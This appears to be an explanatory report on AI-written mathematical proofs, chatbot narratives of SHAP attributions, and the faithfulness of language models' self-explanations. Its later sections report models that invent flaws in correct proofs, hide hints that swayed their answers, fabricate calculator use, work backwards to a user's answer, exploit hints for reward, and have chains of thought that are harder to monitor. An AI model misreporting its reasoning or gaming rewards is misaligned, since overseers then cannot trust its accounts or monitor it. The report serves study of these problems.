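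OpenAI released hundreds of other papers that October, and many readers found them hard to follow. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers because they can be difficult to understand and have incomplete citations. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) objects that this work is the prover's job, and that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas.

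Tao tried to encourage the kind of work Banks and Kerr had done. On 19 October he posted his own sketch of the Landau–Siegel proof. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited readers to explore the new arguments through the closely related tenth discriminant problem. He wanted them to use AI to enhance human understanding of the mathematics rather than replace it.

### How far people have got with the Riemann proof

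On the day of the Riemann release, Tao ranked three new results from most to least "digested". The first, a proof that speeds in an idealized frictionless fluid can become infinite, already had a readable write-up. The second was a similar proof for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. It builds an approximate solution numerically and then shows that an exact one exists. Its strategy was broadly clear and its paper was "technically human-readable", but it still needed a professional write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as Lean code. All three results had Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well people understood them rather than how certain they were.

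Rubinstein posted a 164-page first version of the guide to the Riemann proof the next day and extended it to 265 pages the day after. Nobody can carefully check a hundred new pages of number theory in a day, and Rubinstein describes the text as a working draft and an aid to studying the proof. The guide's central inequality puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. To derive the Riemann hypothesis from this inequality, Rubinstein also needs two estimates for Dirichlet characters, which the guide proves from published theorems. The second version works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

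A reader can therefore rebuild the last part of the argument, from the inequality to the Riemann hypothesis, much as Kerr would. But the inequality depends on the thirteen unproved hypotheses. The guide states them in the language of classical number theory, so someone has to check each one against the Lean code.

Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) contains a much shorter description of the method. As in the Landau–Siegel proof, the argument estimates a determinant from above and below. The main terms of the two estimates contradict each other in the Landau–Siegel case but agree here, leaving a one-sided bound on a sum over primes. A theorem of Landau turns this bound into the result. This description fits well with Rubinstein's central inequality, which suggests that both have the outline right. The details are much harder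 to follow, since the entries of this determinant come from "iterated unitary theta lifts", which few mathematicians work with.

Axiom's paper, posted nine days after the release, extends the method to a larger family of zeta functions. It relies on three theorems from the literature, and Lean has checked the deduction from them. Extending a method is usually good evidence that someone understands it. But the only listed author is the company, which develops AI for mathematics, so it is hard to tell how much of that understanding is human.

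Other people have made maps of the code. One, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows each of the proof's files as a rectangle and highlights where the steps in Alpöge's announcement seem to appear. It grades each match as clear, consistent in name and position, or weakly supported. A GitHub user found the matches by searching the code and reading parts of it, and the map labels them "one reader's interpretation".

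The map also assigns each file to a field of mathematics. A simple classifier picks the field from the names used in the code, and a language model's reading of the file agrees with it only about half the time. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, unless the file belongs to both fields. Because the agreement rate is published, readers know not to rely on a single label. The grades measure only how confident the mapmakers are about where a step is, so a step marked "found clearly" could have a poor explanation, or none.

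McBurnett lists several more attempts from the first ten days. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account that identifies the steps still taken on trust. Rubinstein wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened Lean proof. Bartosz Naskręcki built an atlas with links to individual lines of the code.

On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) looks forward to learning more "as we collectively come to understand it". Two weeks after the release, mathematicians still seemed to be working towards that understanding, whereas Banks had finished a complete, line-by-line account of the Landau–Siegel proof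 in ten days.

### When the chatbot is wrong about a proof

In 2026, the set theorist Asaf Karagila tested how the free version of ChatGPT 5.2 would respond if he presented a correct proof as wrong. He describes the test in *I asked ChatGPT to look at a proof, here's what happened*. He asked where the mistake was in "the incorrect proof" of a theorem from a paper he wrote with Moti Gitik and Yair Hayut. The paper had already been accepted for publication.

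ChatGPT first criticized a step that the paper doesn't contain. When Karagila pointed this out, it agreed with him but claimed that the mistake was in another part of the argument. It defended this claim through several rounds of objections, and told him that a standard property of the objects involved didn't matter. He ran out of free messages before it gave a correct argument or retracted the claim. On another day, he asked it to analyze the proof but didn't suggest that anything was wrong, and it told him that the proof seemed correct.

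In "thinking" mode, Google's Gemini 3 was confused about the authors and made a false claim about a related result, but it corrected itself and judged the proof probably correct. In "Pro" mode, it reported a mistake in Lemma 3.2, which does not exist in the paper. When Karagila pointed this out, Gemini replied that the lemma had been removed in a revision. After he challenged that too, it objected to a different theorem instead.

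These were a handful of conversations about one paper, with leading questions and models that companies have since replaced, so they don't show how often current models invent errors. But they show a weakness in Kerr's method. A reader who follows a bad hint will usually get stuck and realize something is wrong, while one who is told that a correct step is wrong may stop trying to prove it. Karagila could resist because he had written the paper, but he worries that someone who isn't an expert in set theory would be misled.

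Chatbots can also find real errors, and Lean can make their objections much easier to trust. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared online. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Karagila had only ChatGPT's output to go on, whereas an objection like this comes with a formal argument that other people can check.

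Even accurate AI explanations can be poor teaching material. Tao wrote in August 2026 that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ideas, or even obscure them. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors usually leave signs of the steps they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. A text without such signs can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Kerr restores some of the difficulty by asking for the main idea and working out the rest.

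### Does somebody have to understand a proof?

Tao's rule that a proof is incomplete unless a human can properly explain it comes from his view of what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible, finds it inadequate, and adds further requirements. Solutions must also be correct, which Lean helps with, then clearly communicated, then digested and accepted by other mathematicians, and finally absorbed into textbooks. In this last stage, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", and Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process. AI has made the early stages much faster, so proofs now pile up at the later ones.

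By this standard the Riemann proof has passed the second stage and people are working on the third. De Toffoli and Duede would go further and deny that it is a proof. Tao's rule is more useful because it sets a test, that the authors give a clear, expert-level talk, and does not bear on whether the theorem is true. The rule concerns publication, and a journal could apply it while the Lean files are freely available, so it is no reason to keep such code private. The shortened proof, Rubinstein's guide and Axiom's extension all came from people who had those files.

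David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, thinks the profession has been rewarding the wrong things. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), he contrasts "official math", the formal deduction of theorems from axioms, with "secret math", the intuition that people need to work with it. One of his examples is Theorem 0.5, from his own unpublished work, which was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that there should be "something like Theorem 0.5" and finding definitions that made it simple to express. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by other mathematicians.

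If Bessis is right, a machine that supplies only a theorem and a valid proof leaves out the most valuable part. He also warns about incentives, recalling that he once announced a theorem at the bottom of a conference slide and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's reason to write the proof. The rush to simplify the Landau–Siegel proof shows that claiming a result doesn't always discourage further work, at least on a famous problem. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", similar to the credit mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems.

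People who think Tao's rule is too strict often point to chess. Engines have long been far stronger than any human, and players study engine lines even when no grandmaster can say exactly why those lines are good. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, makes a related comparison with Move 37, a famous move in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. *Epistemic Value of Proof* connects forecasts of this kind with a "Standard View" of proof, in which correctness is the ultimate goal, so a machine that guarantees correctness would be the ideal mathematician.

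The chess comparison fits how mathematicians use results. A player can win with a line that nobody can justify. Similarly, number theorists can now drop the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis" from many older theorems, even if they don't know why the hypothesis is true.

As an argument about learning, the comparison with game engines supports Kerr's approach over simply accepting the machine's answer. A player who doesn't see why a move is bad can try it against the engine and watch it fail. The player then understands something about the position, even if the engine offers no words. Kerr's questions to a chatbot serve a similar purpose, but a chatbot's answer can be false in a way that a lost game can't. Lean is closer to the engine in this respect because it rejects a step that doesn't follow, though it doesn't suggest what to try instead.

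People may be able to recover some of what Tao finds missing in machine proofs. In Buzzard's *Discussion* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Tao wrote that machine proofs can be entirely correct but lack the "penumbra" of insight that people gain from failed attempts. Eric Vergo replied that an AI system working with Lean leaves behind its reasoning, code and error messages, which people could save and study, whereas human memories are imperfect and chalkboards get erased. Tao agreed that such records could be valuable, and said that in his own work with the AI system AlphaEvolve, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow cautioned that recording every dead end would make a proof harder to follow.

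Computer scientists faced a similar problem with programs decades ago. In the 1980s, Stan Letovsky wrote a doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program. His system searched programs for familiar patterns and replaced each with a short reference to a library, in the hope that the result would be easier to understand. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Letovsky suggests treating proofs the same way. On his view, a shorter proof is easier to understand, where length excludes definitions and theorems that mathematicians already share. An AI system can make a proof needlessly long by repeating an argument many times when one new definition would cover every case.

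The shortening of the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 76,000 shows how much can be removed. Barreto's three pages also fit Letovsky's idea, since they rely on classical tools that number theorists already know. But size can't be the only criterion, as Letovsky acknowledges. Luke Sernau and colleagues also released a "readable" edition of their rewritten proof, which Rubinstein puts at about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as long as the compact one.

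In Buzzard's thread, Joseph Myers drew a different lesson from programming. He cited the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that programmers write a program's text and also build a shared mental model of how and why it is designed. Myers sees the same thing in Lean's library Mathlib, whose contributors know why they chose one definition over another and what went wrong with the alternatives. An AI system might write a thousand tidy proofs from an awkward definition without reporting the problem. A chatbot explaining those proofs could describe every one correctly and still not tell the reader that a better definition would have made most of them unnecessary.

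## Can a chatbot explain a statistical model's prediction?

A chatbot can put a table of feature attributions into plain words, and strong language models now do this with few mistakes. But the table only summarizes the statistical model, and chatbots often add reasons that aren't in the table. If a bank's letter attributes a refusal to high debts, that explanation could be wrong because the table misrepresents the model or because the chatbot misreported the table.

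### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. Its average prediction is 0.20, and for one applicant it predicts 0.38. SHAP divides the difference of 0.18 among the inputs. It assigns +0.15 to the debt-to-income ratio, +0.07 to missed payments and −0.04 to income.

To get these numbers, SHAP gives the model the applicant's details one at a time. In place of the missing details, it fills in values from other applicants and averages the predictions. The change after each new detail is that input's marginal contribution. This can depend on which details came earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. Three inputs can come in six orders:

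| Orders | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with debt ratio before missed payments | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Three with missed payments before debt ratio | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average | +0.15 | +0.07 | −0.04 |

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

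Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the average prediction when the model has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the debt ratio, the fraction is 1/3 when no input comes before it, 1/6 when only missed payments do, 1/6 when only income does, and 1/3 when both do. The formula gives 0.12/3 + 0.18/6 + 0.12/6 + 0.18/3 = 0.15, which matches the table.

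Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software relies on shortcuts and approximations. The contributions should still add up to the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's, but they can hide how inputs interact. In the example, the debt ratio matters more when the model also has the missed payments, and nobody could tell that from "+0.15".

### What the chatbot adds

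If the bank gave a chatbot these three contributions and asked it to explain the refusal, it might write:

> We declined your application mainly because your high debt makes it hard to keep up with repayments. Your recent missed payments also counted against you. Your steady income helped, but not enough. Paying off some of your debt would improve your chances.

The inputs are in the right order and each one pushes in the right direction. Much of the rest has no support in the numbers:

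- "Declined" is a decision, and the table contains only a risk of 0.38. The bank must also have a cut-off, or a person who decides.
- "High", "recent" and "steady" require an average debt ratio, dates and an income history.
- "Makes it hard to keep up" is a claim about what causes people to default. The contribution of +0.15 describes how the model's output changes when it receives this applicant's debt ratio. The model may use the ratio only because it tends to be high among people who default, whatever the reason.
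- "Would improve your chances" predicts the effect of a change. To find out, someone would have to run the model again with a lower debt ratio.

Causal claims are the hardest to avoid, because many researchers want explanations to include them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) distinguish narratives, which connect inputs and decision through cause and effect, from descriptions that only restate the attribution. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) hope that future systems will "rationalize" predictions, for instance by adding that a house from 1930 is worth more because older houses in that market have better building materials.

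An explanation can sound sensible and still omit important parts of a prediction, as a sample from Lukassen and colleagues shows. The model forecasts that a French household will use 175.44 kWh of electricity in a week, compared with a baseline of 152. The language model's explanation correctly states that the previous week's usage added about 12 kWh and the time of year subtracted about 8. It also includes a guess about the household, that autumn weather reduces its need for heating and cooling. But the five contributions listed in the prompt add up to only 5.35 kWh, which would give a forecast of 157.35. The other 18.09 kWh should come from the four earlier weeks missing from that list. The explanation doesn't mention those weeks, although together they contribute more than the factor it calls the "main driver".

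### An accurate paraphrase can still mislead

Suppose the bank's records contain three almost identical measures of debt, and the model uses all three equally. SHAP could then split debt's +0.15 into three contributions of +0.05, which would move missed payments, at +0.07, to the top of the table. A chatbot that wrote "missed payments were the most important factor" would describe the table accurately but mislead the applicant, because debt as a whole still counts for about twice as much.

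Related inputs are common in real data, and they seem to make attributions less dependable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tests attributions on groups of models that predict about equally well. One test checks whether an attribution correctly ranks the inputs by how sensitive the model is to them. SHAP failed this test in 6% of cases on California house prices and in 26% on wine quality, where the inputs are eleven correlated chemical measurements. LIME, another method, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, failed in 6% and 20% of cases, respectively.

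These failures can occur even when the software calculates SHAP correctly. SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of known and unknown inputs, while sensitivity measures how the prediction changes when one input of a complete case changes. Applicants who ask what to change are asking about sensitivity, and they can't tell from a fluent paraphrase that SHAP measures something else.

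Studies of chatbot explanations usually don't check whether the attributions being explained are faithful to the model. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, say that the usual way of measuring a narrative's faithfulness assumes they are. So when a study reports 98% accuracy, that figure measures only how accurately the narrative reports the attribution table.

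### How often the prose gets the table wrong

He and Martens found errors in 31 of 100 short narratives about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. Each narrative was meant to cover the four inputs with the largest contributions. An error was a wrong value for an input, a wrong rank, or a wrong sign, such as saying that an input raised the prediction when it lowered it. An older DeepSeek model wrote the narratives, and He and Martens deliberately chose the worst of its four runs, so 31% is a pessimistic figure.

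Accuracy was lowest for ranks, at 90.0%, compared with 95.8% for signs and 99.0% for values. Some of the sign errors happened because the attribution contradicted common sense. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it had lowered the chance, as most people would expect. Readers most need accurate explanations of surprising attributions, since these may reveal a fault in the predicting model.

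Van den Bulck and colleagues carried out a larger count in November 2026. They trained models on data about German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an unfavorable prediction, and they asked five language models to explain the three largest contributions. A sixth model extracted the claims from each narrative, and the researchers compared these with the original table. The average accuracy, in percent, was:

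| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

If sign errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's narratives would contain at least one, compared with 64% of GPT-4o mini's. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the real shares should be somewhat lower. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better. But a bank that wants to keep customer data on its own computers may choose a small model, and the small models did worst.

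In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a favorable input as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution. For the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in their favor. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

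For a third of the students, the three largest contributions all pointed towards passing, but the researchers had set the threshold so low that a 10% risk of failure led to remedial classes. An honest explanation would have been that the main factors were favorable but the threshold was strict. Two of the models instead presented strengths as risks, so that students who had never failed a class read that they had "faced challenges in the past".

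These errors affect some groups more than others, even when the language model ignores group membership. More women than men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important input right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Removing gender from the prompt can't fix this error because the years of experience trigger it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no such differences in accuracy. But when the prompt included race, Claude assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with 12% of white applicants. This was true, since the predicting model had no access to race. However, the narratives were limited to 250 words, and those with the assurance covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

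These studies measure only whether a narrative reports values, signs and ranks correctly, so a narrative could score 100% and still contain an invented cause for every contribution.

### Catching the errors

A program can catch many of these errors. In He and Martens's best system, a language model extracts the values, signs and ranks from a draft, and a simple program compares them with the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revises the draft. This reduced the number of faulty narratives from 30 to 3. (The extraction step counted 30 at the start rather than 31, because it makes occasional mistakes too.)

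Polishing the style worked against accuracy. When He and Martens added a model that suggested ways to make the text flow better, 28 narratives were still faulty at the end. Its suggestions included grouping related inputs, which changed their ranks, and reversing an input's contribution so that it fit common sense. An editor who sees only the prose can easily make the same mistakes.

A bank could also use a template instead of a language model, such as "Your debt ratio raised the estimated risk by 15 percentage points." The programmer only has to set up the template correctly once for it to state correctly whether a factor raised or lowered the risk. Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*. AI experts rated the factual correctness of SHAP explanations at 4.55 out of 5 when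 they came from templates and 2.35 when they came from an OpenAI model.

This comparison was small, with 20 expert ratings of each kind across five dialogues. The data also had an unusual format, because the designers had flipped the bar chart to help users, making positive bars point towards the good outcome. Although the prompt described this change, the model sometimes interpreted the bars in the usual way. Clearer input would probably narrow the gap. Even so, participants without a technical background tended to prefer the language model's SHAP explanations.

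### Does the attribution improve the text?

Early studies mostly compared a narrative with the raw attribution. XAIstories, a 2025 project by David Martens and colleagues, used GPT-4 to write stories from SHAP values and, for images, from counterfactuals (small changes that would have altered the prediction). According to Lukassen and colleagues, participants found the stories convincing and useful for communicating with laypeople. This is evidence that the stories were plausible, but it doesn't show whether they would have been less convincing if they hadn't been based on SHAP values.

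Lukassen and colleagues tested this by including explanations with no attribution at all. They combined four forecasting models, three attribution conditions (SHAP, LIME or none), three language models and eight styles of prompt. Leaving out combinations that made no sense, they had 660 explanations of forecasts for the French household's electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each explanation from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the three machine-learning models were:

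| Attribution | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Adding an attribution improved only the rating for relevance to experts, and only slightly. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in that rating, whereas the choice of language model accounted for about 50%. For lay users, texts without an attribution scored as well as those with one.

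Attributions may still be useful. Without one, the language model had the forecast, the household's recent usage, the time of year and the forecasting model's typical error. It could write a sensible paragraph about electricity use from these, but it had no information about how much weight the forecasting model gave to each input. The accuracy rating could not penalize this, because the instructions told the judges to consider only the information in the prompt and not to mark an explanation down for what was missing. The ratings therefore barely distinguished an explanation of the model from an informed guess about the household. Lay readers who have only the text may find it just as hard to tell them apart.

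The comparison between forecasting models supports this reading, because a more transparent model didn't lead to better-rated explanations. One of the four, SARIMAX, is a classical statistical model whose coefficients experts can read directly, and the prompt included them. When none of the models had an attribution, explanations of SARIMAX's forecasts received the lowest average rating, 4.10. Those for XGBoost, which combines over a thousand decision trees and is much harder to read, received 4.39. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that statistical coefficients may be harder for language models to put into everyday language.

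### When a language model grades the explanation

Explingo uses GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into a narrative, then scores the narrative up to 4 each for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. Its grader measures conciseness by word count and uses GPT-4o to judge the rest. A narrative is accurate if its values and signs are right, complete if it covers every input, and fluent if it matches the style of a few human-written examples. Zytek and colleagues suggest that a company could show customers a chart instead whenever a narrative scores too low.

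With no examples to imitate, the narrator scored a perfect 4 for accuracy and completeness but 2.47 for fluency and 0.85 for conciseness. With five handwritten examples, fluency rose to 3.64 and conciseness to 3.67, while accuracy fell to 3.11. The best compromise, using one handwritten example and three that the system had generated and checked, scored between 3.7 and 3.8 on all four measures. As in He and Martens's study, more natural prose seemed to be somewhat less accurate.

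Part of that drop may have come from grading errors. The grader agreed with human labels on 96% of 50 test narratives, but Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on those same narratives until agreement was high enough. It did worse on new material. One narrative said that a mushroom's lack of odor and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous. This matched the SHAP values, but the grader marked it inaccurate. On one set of narratives about malicious PDF files, the average accuracy score was zero. The examples for that set used words such as "larger", and the grader had no typical file sizes to compare with.

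The group had earlier proposed a middle grade for narratives that are "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because people and language models couldn't apply it consistently. That is understandable, but an unsupported causal claim often belongs in this category. Without the middle grade, the chatbot's letter about the loan could get full marks for accuracy.

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, tested more directly whether a language model can judge faithfulness. They had GPT-5.4 rate thousands of explanations from SHAP, LIME and other methods, on a scale of 1 to 7, for how closely each reflected the predicting model's real reasoning. For SHAP and LIME, they also removed the inputs each explanation ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction should change a lot if the explanation has identified the important inputs.

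GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had almost no relationship to the results of the removal test (correlation −0.127). If it could recognize faithful explanations, its ratings should have risen with those results. The test is itself flawed, because removing inputs can create unrealistic cases. But the more basic problem is that GPT-5.4 could not examine the predicting model. Its prompt contained the explanation, some context and the name of the method. It may have rated SHAP highly for faithfulness partly because SHAP has a good reputation.

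GPT-5.4's ratings of six explanations of one case agreed fairly well with those of 48 people (correlation 0.693). So a language model can give a reasonable estimate of how people will rate an explanation. This agreement doesn't show that it can judge faithfulness well, because neither GPT-5.4 nor the people could examine the predicting model.

A language model used as a judge may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the explanation. For example, if both are biased toward treating longer experience as helpful to an employee, the judge may miss an explanation that wrongly says so. Judges also tend to favor text from their own family of models. In the factorial study, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two judges and also wrote the highest-rated explanations. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

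It is safer to use the language model only to extract a narrative's claims, and have a simple program compare them with the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. Someone still has to run the predicting model to check whether the table describes it accurately.

### What EU law asks for

In the European Union, people can have a legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved, a requirement the Court of Justice interpreted in February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Telling the customer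 how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when they are affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, education and employment. Van den Bulck and colleagues quote the article as promising a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so the date may have changed.

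A chatbot's paraphrase could help a bank meet these requirements, since most applicants would find a raw SHAP table hardly easier to understand than a formula. But a paraphrase of the table alone would probably fall short. The bank would have to add its cut-off and state whether an employee reviewed the case or could have overruled the model, because the table doesn't include this information. It would also have to remove any causes the chatbot invented and correct any wrong signs, because the court asked for the principles actually applied. If the letter tells applicants what they could change, the bank should first run the model with the changed values.

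## Can a model explain its own answers?

A language model can only partly explain its own answers. Its account of an answer, called a self-explanation, is somewhat useful for predicting how the model will answer similar questions. But it often omits something that changed the answer, and it may describe a method the model didn't use. Training can make self-explanations more faithful, though the evidence for this comes mainly from small models and narrow tasks.

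### How Claude added 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this, Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but when the researchers traced the computation, they found that Claude had worked out the sum differently.

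The network ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other found only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

Nobody can tell how a model reached an answer by reading the network's activations directly. *Circuit Tracing* describes the researchers' method, which starts with building a "replacement model". They train a more interpretable component to imitate part of the network, then put it in that part's place. The component breaks the activity into features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the features that contributed to an answer.

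For addition, the researchers recorded each feature's activity on 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They also altered features to see whether the output changed. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also helps Claude predict publication years in academic references, where a journal's volume number plus a fixed starting year gives the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature does the adding.

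This is good evidence that Claude's explanation was unfaithful, although the replacement model is only an approximation and the method gives no clear picture for many other prompts. The researchers think the mismatch arose because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data but learned to add through a separate process, and nothing required the two to agree.

The same team looked at chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the reasoning was faithful, because Claude did find the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. In one version, it wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers saw no sign of any calculation.

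In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. (With the angle in radians, it is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning led to the new suggestion. In the square root problem, Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

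### Testing an explanation from the outside

Tracing a computation takes specialists with access to the network. Most researchers use a simpler test in which they change one thing in a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must decide whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did so to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers insert one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Since nothing else in the question changed, that word must have caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

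Such a test has four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Many studies report only a disclosure rate, which is the share of changed answers (the top row) where the explanation mentions the insertion. A model could score 100% by mentioning every insertion, even those that didn't change the answer. Cheah and colleagues therefore use a correlation that covers all four outcomes, and they count it as zero for a model that always mentions the insertion. If an insertion changes 40 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention it in 30 of those cases and in 10 of the other 60, the disclosure rate is 75% but the correlation is 0.58.

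A good score on either measure shows only that the explanation handled the planted factor correctly. The rest of the explanation could still be false.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning.

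Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, including a user's suggested answer, metadata that gave the answer away and information that someone had obtained unethically. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. After further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought disclosed them in fewer than 2% of cases.

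Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers in all. Hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

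Models disclosed some hints much less often than others. Across all 12 models, the rate was 53.9% when the user had suggested an answer and 35.5% for "consistency" hints, which encourage a model to stick to an answer it seems to have given already. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

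The rates also depend on what counts as a disclosure. Young had earlier applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For user suggestions, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. It is therefore risky to conclude from Young's 89.9% and Chen's 25% that models have become that much more honest.

Most people read only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

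### What companies report about newer models

The leading companies don't publish disclosure rates that would extend this series to the models of autumn 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had released up to mid-October. None reports a full set of faithfulness tests. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models.

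Much of the evidence is discouraging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Its reasoning was also less faithful in some scenarios. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning readable and informative. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less in more powerful models.

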